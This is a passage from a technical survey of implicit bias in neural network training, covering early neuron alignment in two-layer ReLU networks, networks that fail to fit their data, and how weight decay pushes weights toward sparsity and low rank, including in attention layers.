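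## Neuron alignment in ReLU networks, and networks that never fit the data

In a linear network, small initial weights delay learning of the weaker components of the solution, but training can still learn them later. This is not guaranteed in a ReLU network. Its neurons turn toward a few directions while their weights are still tiny, and if fitting the data later requires a neuron that points in another direction, there may be none left. Training can then stop short of a perfect fit, however wide the network is.

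### Neurons turn before they grow

A two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j and aⱼ is its output weight. A neuron is active on an example if wⱼ · xₖ > 0. With n examples and half the mean squared error as the loss, gradient flow obeys

dwⱼ/dt = aⱼDⱼ  and  daⱼ/dt = wⱼ · Dⱼ, where Dⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ)) xₖ

The sum covers only the examples that activate neuron j. While all the weights are small, f(xₖ) is close to zero, so Dⱼ is nearly (1/n) Σₖ yₖxₖ. Dⱼ then depends only on the data and on which examples activate the neuron, and the neurons do not affect one another.

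Suppose a neuron's output weight a is positive and equal to ‖w‖, and let θ be the angle between w and D. As in the product model, a² − ‖w‖² never changes, so a and ‖w‖ stay equal. While the same examples stay active, the neuron's size grows at the relative rate ‖D‖ cos θ, and the angle shrinks at the rate ‖D‖ sin θ. Neither rate depends on α, so turning takes equally long at every α. But a neuron of size α must grow by a factor of about 1/α before it matters to the output, which takes a time of about log(1/α)/‖D‖.

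For example, if ‖D‖ = 1 and the neuron starts at size 10⁻⁶, at a right angle to D, then after 5 units of time it points within 1° of D, but its size is still below 10⁻⁴. Reaching size 1 would take about 14.5 units in total.

This first phase is called early alignment. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that it happens on general datasets when α is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width. The theorem excludes neurons that start almost exactly opposite to their target direction, because these can take arbitrarily long to turn.

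The same order of events appears with SGD. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) reports a run with 1,000 neurons in which the loss hardly changed while the neurons changed direction, then fell quickly as they aligned. In further runs, the initial weights predicted how much each neuron would contribute to the final fit.

### How many directions there are

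As a neuron turns, it can become active on new examples or inactive on old ones, which changes D. It stops turning when it points along the D that its own active examples produce. Boursier and Flammarion call such a D an extremal vector. In symbols, it is a nonzero vector that satisfies

D = (1/n) Σₖ yₖxₖ, summed over the examples with D · xₖ > 0

Neurons with negative output weights turn toward −D instead, so for them the sum covers the examples with D · xₖ < 0.

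In a dataset with inputs (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1) and answers 1, 0.1 and 1, the second input coordinate is always 1 and acts as a bias. A neuron active on all three examples has D = (0, 0.7). A neuron pointing in that direction is also active on all three, so this D is extremal. A neuron active only on the first example has D = (−0.3, 0.33). As it turns toward that vector, it becomes active on the other two examples, and its D becomes (0, 0.7). This dataset has only one extremal vector.

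Each pattern of active and inactive examples allows at most one extremal vector, and most allow none. Boursier and Flammarion (2025) proved in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that as the number of samples n grows, D approaches its average over the whole data distribution, with an error of order √(d log n / n) for d-dimensional inputs. The extremal vectors of a large dataset therefore lie near those of the distribution, and the distribution can have very few.

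A linear rule, y = β · x plus noise, shows why. Suppose x and −x are equally likely. Apart from the noise, yx equals (β · x)x, which is the same for x and −x. Every neuron is active on one half of the possible inputs, and the other half is its mirror image, so the average of yx over the active half is the same for every neuron. This leaves only two directions, one for each sign of the output weight. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that the number of directions also stays small when a small ReLU network generates the answers.

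Orthogonal inputs, which require at least as many dimensions as examples, give the opposite result. Learning from one example leaves a neuron's response to the others unchanged, so a neuron that starts inactive on an example never becomes active on it. A neuron with a positive output weight turns toward a weighted sum of the positively labelled examples on which it was active at the start. Each non-empty subset of these examples gives a different direction, so ten positively labelled examples allow 1,023 directions. Boursier and Flammarion put the total for n examples at order 2ⁿ.

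### Wide networks that act like narrow ones

ReLU neurons that point in the same direction count as one effective unit, so a network whose 10,000 neurons point in only two directions has two effective units. Some authors call this clustering "condensation".

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved a version of the alignment result for classifiers with a slightly smoothed ReLU. Neurons that reach the directions most strongly correlated with the labels grow fastest, and the others stay negligible in comparison. The number of these leading directions depends on the data, not on the network's width. Until the weights reach ordinary size, the network behaves like a narrow one with one neuron per leading direction.

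These results are for two layers. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, describes the extension to deeper ReLU networks as wide open.

### Three points that no width can fit

Two neurons are enough to fit the three examples above. The function ReLU(0.05 − 1.056u) + ReLU(0.05 + 1.056u), where u is the first coordinate, gives almost exactly 1, 0.1 and 1. Training from small weights does not reach this function, even with infinitely many neurons.

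Every neuron with a positive output weight either turns toward (0, 0.7) or is inactive on all three examples and never moves. The aligned neurons grow together until the network outputs 0.7 everywhere, the best linear fit. The outputs are then 0.3 too low at the two outer points and 0.6 too high at the middle one.

A positive neuron active only on the first point would reduce the loss, but none remains. A negative neuron cannot help. The middle input lies halfway between the outer two, so a ReLU's response there is at most the average of its responses at the outer two. A negative neuron would therefore lower the outer outputs, which are already too low, by at least as much on average as it lowers the middle one.

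Boursier and Flammarion proved that this happens for a range of similar datasets. Earlier theorems show that infinitely wide networks reach zero loss if the activation is smooth or there are infinitely many examples. Under either assumption, every direction always has some neurons pointing along it, whereas early alignment with an ordinary ReLU can leave whole regions of directions without neurons.

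A wide enough network does fit the three points if it uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero. A ReLU network also fits them if its incoming weights start larger than its output weights, because the output weights can then change sign. But in another experiment, a network that started this way still failed, becoming equivalent to one with five neurons on data that needed eight. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate α may best balance fitting the data and keeping the solution simple.

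### When failing to fit improves predictions

Their 2025 paper shows that the same mechanism can be useful when the answers contain noise. The theorem covers the linear rule y = β · x plus noise, with enough neurons to fit every example. If α is at most of order 1/d and there are more than about d³ log d examples, then with high probability gradient flow ends at

f(x) = ReLU(β₊ · x) − ReLU(−β₋ · x)

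Here β₊ is the ordinary least squares fit (the linear function with the smallest squared error) to the examples with β · x ≥ 0, and β₋ is the same kind of fit to the rest. With many samples, β₊ and β₋ are nearly equal, so the network is almost exactly linear. It never fits the noise, however long it is trained, and its excess test error shrinks in proportion to d/n.

The proof follows the same steps as the three-point example. All positive neurons align in one direction and all negative neurons in the opposite one. Each group then grows like a single neuron until it reaches the least squares fit on its half of the data, and training converges to a local minimum.

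The assumptions are restrictive. The input distribution must be symmetric, have a covariance close to the identity, and leave a gap around the boundary where β · x = 0. The output weights must also start at least twice as large as the incoming weights, so that every neuron aligns in time.

Boursier and Flammarion dropped the gap and the condition on the output weights in their simulations. They trained networks of 10,000 neurons with SGD for 8 million steps, using Gaussian inputs and noise with variance 0.09. With 5 inputs, each network had 60,000 weights. The network trained on 500 examples fitted them perfectly but predicted much worse than least squares. With 5,000 examples, the network no longer fitted the data, and its test loss was only slightly above that of least squares. The share of neurons with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the least squares direction, ignoring sign, rose from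 31% at 500 examples to 91% at 5,000.

They call the sample size at which this change happens the optimisation threshold. The change is gradual in some settings:

| True rule | Inputs | Perfect fits end near | Losses approach the noise level near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 2,000 examples | 3,000 examples |
| Linear | 10 | 10,000 examples | 80,000 examples |
| Five ReLU neurons | 5 | 2,000 examples | 17,000 examples |

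Doubling the number of inputs multiplied the two sample sizes for the linear rule by about 5 and 27, while the same doubling multiplies d³ log d by about 11. The simulations therefore confirm that sample size grows steeply with dimension, but they do not establish the exponent.

Qiao and colleagues had attributed such failures to training steps too large for gradient descent to settle at a perfect fit. Boursier and Flammarion tested this by continuing a run on 8,000 examples while lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. The training loss only fell from about 0.082 to just above 0.0815. A second test is more informative, because a rate that small nearly halts training. They trained a network from scratch at a rate of 0.001, and it also ended near the least-squares solution.

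Alignment is a less certain explanation of the results for other activations. Networks with GeLU, a smooth activation used in GPT-2, failed to fit even 500 examples with either SGD or Adam. Theory predicts that infinitely wide networks with smooth activations fit their data, so 10,000 neurons may be far too few for that theory to apply.

Whether a network's failure to fit the data is useful or harmful depends on whether the remaining error is noise. In the three-point example, the network outputs 0.7 at the middle point, where the training target is 0.1. Ignoring that target is right if it is a bad measurement of a constant quantity, but if the true curve dips in the middle, the network has missed the pattern. The training data and the outcome of training are the same in both cases.

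The result also bypasses the usual argument about norms, because training reaches a simple function that generalises well without ever reaching a perfect fit.

### Orthogonal data leave enough directions

On orthogonal data, a perfect fit is easy because there are many extremal directions. A random neuron has a one-quarter probability of being active on a given example and having the right output sign for it. With 40 neurons and 1,000 examples, the chance that any example has no such neuron is therefore only about 1%.

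In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) proved that, in the limit of small α, a width of order log n is enough to fit the data perfectly with high probability. Training moves from saddle to saddle, and at each one a single neuron grows and fits all the remaining examples on which it is active. The final squared norm is of order √n, within a constant factor of the smallest possible, so training approximately minimises the norm. Earlier work had shown that it usually misses the exact minimum unless the width is exponential in n.

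### Few directions and low rank

Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU changes the result for nearly orthogonal data. A leaky neuron responds at least weakly to every example, so it can become fully active on examples to which it first responded only weakly. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer leaky ReLU classifiers in which only the first layer learns. Its near-orthogonality condition holds for typical Gaussian data when the input dimension is well above n².

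They proved that under gradient flow from any initial scale, all neurons with positive output weights become identical in the limit, as do all those with negative ones. The first-layer matrix then has rank at most two, and the decision boundary is linear. The limit is also the unique network with the smallest norm relative to its margin, whereas Lyu and Li's theorem for general homogeneous networks guarantees only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for this minimum.

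The initial scale instead affects how soon the rank falls. Frei and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest singular value. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.03, although the ordinary rank is 4. A random initial matrix has a stable rank comparable to its smaller dimension. For a smoothed leaky ReLU, they proved that if the initial weights are small enough compared with the first gradient step, that step reduces the stable rank to at most a constant, and it stays there. This happens because the step outweighs the initial weights and pushes all neurons in a common direction.

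They also trained ordinary ReLU networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, a setting the theory does not cover. The stable rank never fell below 74.0 in a million steps with a standard initialisation, but it fell to 3.25 when the initial weights were 50 times smaller. Training and test accuracy were essentially the same in both runs, so the simpler weights did not visibly improve generalisation.

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, showed that gradient flow on ReLU networks need not minimise the rank of the weight matrices. Their network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and it must fit two examples whose input vectors are between 90° and 180° apart. If the two target outputs are linearly independent, a network with a rank-one first layer can fit both examples perfectly, with its two neurons pointing in exactly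 opposite directions and each active on a different example. But if gradient flow from small weights reaches zero loss, the first layer always has rank two.

The solution is often not close to rank one. For inputs 120° apart and a suitable random start, the theorem gives at least a 22% chance that the neurons end between 60° and 150° apart, with similar sizes. This happens because, during early alignment, a neuron active on only one input turns toward that input, and nothing pushes the two neurons into opposite directions. This solution and the rank-one solution both have two effective units, so they differ in rank but not in the number of units.

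### When the simplest feature is unreliable

The linear boundary learned on nearly orthogonal data can hurt test accuracy. Frei and colleagues give an example with four clusters of inputs, centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, with μ₁ and μ₂ orthogonal. The first two clusters have one label and the last two have the other, so no linear boundary does better than chance on new examples. With enough dimensions, gradient flow still fits the training set perfectly, but the resulting network has 50% test error at any initial scale. If the data consist of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, the same bias helps because a linear boundary is ideal.

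According to a summary in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), Shah and colleagues found in 2020 that networks can rely entirely on the simplest feature and ignore more complex ones. This made the networks more fragile when the data changed or when someone altered the inputs to mislead them. It could reduce accuracy even when the simple feature was the less predictive one. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem reliably. One cause is that a simple feature may lower the training loss enough that training does little to develop the others.

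Paren's own experiments used parities of different lengths as features of adjustable difficulty. Transformers did better with noisy features but had difficulty learning complex ones that predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, and only they were trained with weight decay and dropout, so the difference may not come from architecture alone.

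It is unclear when a larger α would reduce the harm. It does not help in the four-cluster example, where every initial scale leads to a linear boundary. Tsoy and Konstantinov's theory suggested that the preference for simple features grows stronger late in training, so features from the middle of training should transfer better to new conditions. Their experiments supported this on images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, a test that Shah and colleagues had introduced. But the theory assumes small initial weights, so it does not show whether networks that start with larger weights rely less on simple features.

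## Which functions weight decay prefers

Small initial weights favour simple solutions through the path that training takes. Weight decay also changes what training minimises, so we can study which function has the lowest total of loss and penalty separately from whether training finds it. If the network can fit the data, that function becomes the fit with the smallest weight norm as the weight decay strength λ approaches zero.

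### How a squared penalty removes neurons

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and output weight a adds a ReLU(w · x) to the output. Multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves this contribution unchanged, but the neuron's share of the penalty becomes

½(a²/c² + c²‖w‖²)

The product of the two terms in brackets does not depend on c, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. They are equal at c² = |a|/‖w‖, where the neuron's penalty is |a|‖w‖. For example, a neuron with a = 8 and ‖w‖ = 2 has a penalty of 34. Rescaling with c = 2 gives its incoming and outgoing weights a norm of 4 each and reduces the penalty to 16. At any minimum of the penalised loss, each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm, whatever the architecture. Parhi and Nowak (2023) call this the neural balance theorem in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*.

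For a two-layer network, weight decay therefore amounts to a penalty of λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖. Its terms are not squared, so it favours sparse solutions, as in the linear model whose slopes were products of two weights. Splitting a neuron into identical parts doesn't reduce the penalty, but merging different neurons can reduce it a lot. Suppose two neurons have output weight 1 and incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every training example activates both or neither. A single neuron with output weight 1 and incoming weights (1, 1) gives the same outputs on these examples, and reduces the penalty from 2λ to √2λ ≈ 1.41λ.

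If the network has several outputs, a becomes a vector v of output weights and the neuron's penalty becomes ‖v‖‖w‖. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this penalty encourages outputs to share neurons. When two outputs need the same feature, one neuron with ‖w‖ = 1 that feeds both with weight 1 has a penalty of √2, while using a separate neuron for each output gives a total penalty of 2.

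### One input: the total change of slope

With a single input and a bias b, the neuron a ReLU(wx + b) is flat on one side of the point x = −b/w and sloped on the other. The slope changes by a|w| at that kink. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the neuron's cost is thus the size of its slope change, wherever the kink lies. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that the smallest cost of any function f, with as many neurons as it needs, is

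max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The first term is the total change of slope, to which each kink contributes the size of its jump. The second term matters for nearly straight functions. For instance, f(x) = x has no change of slope, but it takes two neurons, which have a total penalty of 2.

Joining the data points with straight segments always gives a minimum-norm fit, as long as the two end segments have suitable slopes, but there are usually other minimum-norm fits. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the segments have slopes 0, 1 and 2, so this fit has kinks at x = 1 and x = 2 and a total slope change of 2. A function that is zero up to x = 1.5 and then rises with slope 2 also passes through all four points, with one kink and the same total slope change. A smooth curve that follows (x − 1)² between x = 1 and x = 2 and is straight elsewhere also fits the points with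 a total slope change of 2, though it needs infinitely many neurons. All three fits have the same penalty.

Savarese and colleagues saw the same thing in practice when they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons on ten points with λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the smallest possible cost, 4.35, but learned different functions.

### Penalising the biases

If the penalty includes the biases, the neuron costs |a|√(w² + b²), which equals its slope change times √(1 + x²), where x is the position of the kink. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, proved that the cost of a function is then ∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx, if the network may add a straight line without penalty. For the four points, this breaks the tie:

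| Fit | Position of kinks | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalised biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segments | 1 and 2 | 2 | √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 |
| Smooth curve | Spread from 1 to 2 | 2 | 3.62 |
| Single kink | 1.5 | 2 | 2√3.25 ≈ 3.61 |

In all three fits, the slope changes have an average position of 1.5. Because √(1 + x²) curves upward, putting the whole change at the average position gives a smaller penalty than spreading it out. Boursier and Flammarion proved that the minimum-norm fit under this penalty is always unique and, under conditions on the data, has as few kinks as possible.

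The preference for a single kink is slight, about 1% here. If we add 100 to every input, the difference between one kink and two falls below a millionth, because √(1 + x²) is almost straight that far from zero. Boursier and Flammarion nevertheless expect the result to describe networks whose explicit penalty omits the biases. Gradient steps update biases like any other weights, so the implicit bias of training should act on them too.

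A minimum-norm fit passes through every training point, so it fits the noise even if it has few kinks. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) cites a 2024 result showing that, in regression with one input, this overfitting can be "tempered", with bounded extra error, or "catastrophic", with error that grows without limit, depending on how one measures the error.

With several inputs, a ReLU neuron bends the function along a line, plane or hyperplane instead of at a point. Ongie and Soudry (2019) extended the theorem to this case in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*. Their norm uses the Radon transform, which adds up a function's values over each hyperplane, as a CT scanner does with X-rays. Roughly, the norm measures the total bending along all hyperplanes. For a function of d inputs, having more than d + 1 integrable derivatives is sufficient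 for a finite norm, but this condition becomes very demanding for high-dimensional data.

### Linear layers and low rank

Two linear layers with weight matrices A and B compute the matrix W = ABᵀ, and their weight decay penalty is ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). One column of A and one column of B, each of length √s, can produce a component of W with singular value s, which adds ½(s + s) = s to the penalty. Building every component this way gives a total penalty equal to the sum of the singular values, which is the nuclear norm of W. No other factorisation of W has a smaller penalty, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the nuclear norm is at most ‖A‖‖B‖, which is at most ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

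With L layers, each layer contributes a factor s^(1/L) to the component, so its squared weights add up to L s^(2/L). Weight decay then penalises Σ sᵢ^(2/L), a power of what mathematicians call the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm. Depth can change which of two matrices is cheaper:

| Layers | Cost of singular values 2.5 and 0 | Cost of singular values 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2 |
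| 3 | 1.84 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 2 |
| Limit of many | 1 | 2 |

(The table leaves out the common factor L.) As depth goes to infinity, the penalty becomes the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) points out that the penalty is not convex for networks with more than two layers. With four layers, for example, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a penalty of 1, but their average has a penalty of 1.41. Moving gradually from one low-rank fit to another can therefore pass through fits with a higher penalty. The same work notes that linear convolutional networks are biased toward functions built from few frequencies instead of low rank.

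*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) derives the effect of the two-layer penalty on a target when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A component of strength s shrinks to s − λ if s exceeds λ, and to zero otherwise. In the earlier example with strengths 2 and 1, weight decay of λ = 1.2 leaves 0.8 and 0. The same decay on a single weight matrix would shrink each component to s/(1 + λ), which gives 0.91 and 0.45 and keeps the rank at two. Weight decay on two layers can therefore permanently remove a weaker component that small initial weights would only delay.

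Adding linear layers to a ReLU network has a similar effect, but only when there is more than one input variable. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) proves that, with one input variable, the extra layers only raise the minimum weight-decay penalty needed to represent each function to a fixed power, so the minimum-norm fits stay the same. With more input variables, the layers add a Schatten penalty on the matrix of incoming weights, which favours functions that vary along only a few input directions.

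### Rank for nonlinear functions

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks in which every hidden layer is nonlinear. A nonlinear function has no single natural rank, so Jacot used two definitions. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move as the input varies near any one point. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can compress its input to k numbers and then compute the output from those alone.

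A layer that passes k positive numbers on unchanged needs k weights equal to 1, so its squared norm is k. In a very deep network, a few layers can compress the input to k numbers and a few more can compute the output from them, while the rest pass the k numbers along. The squared norm per layer is then close to k. Jacot proved that for any piecewise linear function, the smallest squared norm per layer approaches a value between the two ranks as depth grows.

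This preference for low rank can become too strong. A function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite training set whose inputs are all different. It can project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then map each point to its output. With enough layers, the minimum-norm fit is therefore close to rank one even if the true function has a higher rank. Matrix completion does not have this problem, because a rank-one matrix cannot fit arbitrary entries. Jacot argues that networks of intermediate depth can recover the true rank, and that more data widens this range of depths.

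### Rank bounds for SGD

The results above describe exact minima. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, instead bound the rank of the weights that SGD produces, whether or not it reaches a minimum. Each step multiplies a layer's weight matrix by 1 − ηλ and subtracts a gradient. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has rank one, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. After n steps, the matrix equals the old one times (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, plus a part of rank at most nB. Once the old part has shrunk enough, what remains is nearly the sum of recent updates. If the layer's norm settles down, its weight matrix ends within a relative distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

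B log(2/ε) / (ηλ)

For a convolutional layer, one must also multiply by the number of image patches it processes. (Galanti and colleagues write the penalty as λ‖w‖² without the factor ½, which puts 2ηλ in the denominator.)

With a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 960,000. The largest weight matrix in ResNet-18 cannot have a rank above 512, so the theorem does not restrict the rank of an ordinary layer. For a network 10,000 neurons wide, trained with a batch size of 6 and strong weight decay, Galanti and colleagues did find a bound below the width, but only for ε of at least 0.3.

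The formula is more useful for predicting trends. It implies that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay should all lower the rank. Galanti and colleagues confirmed all three in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found similar trends in several other architectures. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on rank. Among networks that fitted the training set perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and higher test accuracy. But batch size also changes the noise in the gradients, so the lower rank may not have caused the higher accuracy. Galanti and colleagues conclude that low rank is not crucial for generalisation and is associated with only a slight improvement in it.

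*Towards Better Generalization* (Chen, Yi and Yang, 2024) obtains a much lower rank from a stronger assumption. The assumption is that a two-layer ReLU network reaches a point where the penalised loss has zero gradient on every possible batch of a given size. Swapping one example in a batch for another then leaves the gradient unchanged, so all examples must produce the same gradient of the unpenalised loss, which must exactly balance the weight decay. Since a single example's gradient with respect to the first-layer weight matrix has rank one, that matrix does too.

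This assumption rules out nearly all real data. The rows of an example's gradient are multiples of its input, so the gradients can be equal and nonzero only if all inputs lie on one line through the origin. For other data, the first layer would have to be zero. Chen and colleagues also prove a version for gradients that are merely small, where the distance to a rank-one matrix is at most 2B/λ times the largest batch gradient. With B = 16 and λ = 0.0005, that factor is 64,000, so the gradients would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

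In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) assume only that the full gradient of the penalised loss is zero. For each layer, they divide the largest singular value by the square root of the sum of squared weights. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and less than 1 for matrices of higher rank. They prove a lower bound on its average over the layers, which rises with λ. This bound is also loose at ordinary values of λ. For a three-layer classifier with λ = 0.0005, it is about 0.009, while any matrix of rank 1,000 or less has a ratio of at least 0.03.

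In Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori's experiments, small ReLU networks moved closer to rank one as λ grew, even when they misclassified many training examples. So low rank can be a sign that weight decay has kept the network from fitting the data. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also measured published language models, including GPT-J with 6 billion weights, and found ratios typical of much smaller matrices. These measurements don't isolate the effect of weight decay, because they include no matching models trained without it.

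They also found a practical use for the way weight decay erases the initial weights. They trained two networks on different tasks, with the inputs for one task orthogonal to the inputs for the other, then added their weights. The combined network did nearly as well on each task as the network trained on it. In a layer that receives the raw inputs, the data can change the weights only along the directions of the training inputs. Weight decay shrinks the part of the weights that lies along other directions, like the leftover in the three-weight model, so the two networks end up using different directions. When the decay was too weak, the combined network did much worse.

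### Attention layers

Transformers are nonlinear, but they contain pairs of weight matrices that multiply each other directly. An attention head uses the product of its key and query matrices to compute which positions to attend to, and the product of its value and projection matrices to compute what to pass on. Each product acts like a two-layer linear network, so an L2 penalty on the factors should favour a low-rank product.

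Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, for any differentiable loss, every local minimum with the L2 penalty on the factors is also a local minimum with a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, among matrices of the rank that the factors allow. Under gradient flow, the two penalised losses also approach each other exponentially fast if the weights stay bounded, because weight decay shrinks the imbalance between the factors. The pressure towards low rank can therefore begin long before training converges. For AdamW, they derived a similar result only under simplifying assumptions.

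They then trained transformers with 125 million weights on 10 billion tokens of text, using AdamW and different amounts of decay for the attention layers and for the fully connected layers. Stronger decay on attention clearly lowered the rank of both products. Its effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error on new text, was small:

| Decay on fully connected layers | No decay on attention | 0.1 on attention | 0.25 on attention |
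|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Moderate decay on attention helped slightly in every row, and stronger decay removed some or all of that gain. The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.03, so some of these differences are barely measurable. Decay on the fully connected layers had a larger effect. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that low-rank attention can harm language models, but their table shows harm only relative to the best setting and doesn't separate the effect of rank from other effects of decay.

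They also examined Llama 2, a published model with 7 billion weights. In most of its attention heads, the paired matrices were closely balanced, and the L2 penalty on the factors almost equalled the nuclear norm of their product. One would expect this if weight decay had pushed these products towards low rank.

### Penalising rank directly

Ordinary weight decay penalises the nuclear norm only where two matrices multiply each other. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) applies a nuclear-norm penalty to every weight matrix separately. Ordinary decay multiplies all singular values by the same factor, while this method subtracts the same amount from each. Shrinking singular values of 2 and 0.1 by 1% gives 1.98 and 0.099. Subtracting 0.01 from each instead gives 1.99 and 0.09, so the smaller value loses 10% and the larger only 0.5%.

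In a language model with 257 million weights, spectral weight decay roughly halved the effective rank, a smooth count of the significant singular values. Validation loss was 1.1% higher than without any decay. The lower rank made models easier to compress. When loss was allowed to rise by 4%, a model with 500 million weights could be compressed by a factor of 1.89 with spectral weight decay, against 1.14 with standard decay.

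Spectral weight decay's preference for low rank slightly worsened results on ordinary text, but it improved accuracy when many training labels were wrong. Andriianov and colleagues replaced 60% of the labels in several classification tasks with random ones and tested on clean data. Compared with the L2 penalty, spectral weight decay raised accuracy by up to 17.8 percentage points on MNIST, with only 3,000 training examples, and by up to 4.6 points on text. The networks also memorised fewer of the wrong labels.

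Theory for simpler networks also suggests that noisy data need more than an infinitesimal penalty. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies diagonal linear networks, where weight decay becomes an ℓ1 penalty, and networks with squared activations, where it becomes a nuclear-norm penalty. The targets have many components of steadily decreasing strength, and the training labels are noisy. When a diagonal network has about as many examples as inputs and λ is small, the excess test error grows as λ^(−2/3), so making the decay a thousand times weaker raises the error about a hundredfold. A well-chosen λ avoids this peak, and the error then falls with more data as fast as any method could achieve. In this setting, the minimum-norm fit is a poor choice because it reproduces the noise. The paper uses its equations beyond the range in which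 they have been proved, but they closely matched the simulations.

### Whether training reaches the minimum

A penalised loss can have spurious local minima, where training stops although a better solution exists. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) shows that such minima become rare in two-layer ReLU networks that are wide enough. It divides weight space into regions according to which neurons are active on which examples and the signs of the output weights. With n examples and d inputs, a width of order min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ), up to a logarithmic factor, is enough for almost every region to contain a global minimum and no spurious local minima.

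The proof relies on a global minimum that uses at most n + 1 neurons, each with a particular pattern of activity. A region contains an equally good solution if its neurons include all of these patterns. This is likely once the network has many more neurons than there are possible patterns, just as buying enough random packs of cards is likely to complete a set. Even a small problem with 100 examples and five inputs allows about 16 million patterns, counting the sign of the output weight.

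Without weight decay, a width of order n/d already makes regions with spurious minima rare. Adding the penalty makes the problem harder because very few of the many perfect fits have the smallest norm. In many simpler problems, a squared penalty makes the solution easier to find.

Boursier and colleagues prove that an exponential width is also necessary on orthogonal data. Neurons trained on such data keep their initial activity patterns, and the global minimum requires two exact patterns. For a network with a million neurons and 100 examples, half with positive answers and half with negative, the chance that gradient flow ends at a global minimum is below one in a billion at any initial scale, if λ is not too large. Missing the minimum may do little harm, however, since Town and colleagues' theorem guarantees a norm within a constant factor of the smallest possible, at far smaller widths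 and without weight decay.

The initial scale matters on other data. With a large α, the activity patterns are still nearly random when the network first fits the training set, and weight decay then slowly moves the network towards a nearby minimum. In this case, Boursier and colleagues expect their result about regions to be a useful guide. With a small α, early alignment has turned the neurons towards a few directions, and the regions that training can still reach may contain no global minimum.

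They prove that this happens for a family of datasets in which a single neuron can fit every example. One such dataset has inputs close to (1, 0, 0), (8/9, −4/9, 1/9) and (8/9, 4/9, 1/9), with target outputs of about 0.80, 0.78 and 0.78. One neuron with incoming weights (0.8, 0, 0.6) and output weight 1 fits them with a weight decay penalty of 1. Two neurons can fit them with a penalty of about 0.991. The larger neuron, with incoming weights of about (0.80, −0.04, 0.46), fits the first two examples but gives slightly too low an output on the third. The smaller neuron responds only to the third example and makes up the difference.

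If α is small enough and λ is small compared with α, gradient flow from typical starting weights ends with all active neurons pointing in one direction, however wide the network is. This solution has fewer effective units than the minimum-norm solution, but its norm is larger, by less than 1% in this example. The penalty itself therefore favours the more complicated fit here, whereas in the one-input case penalising the biases favoured fewer kinks.

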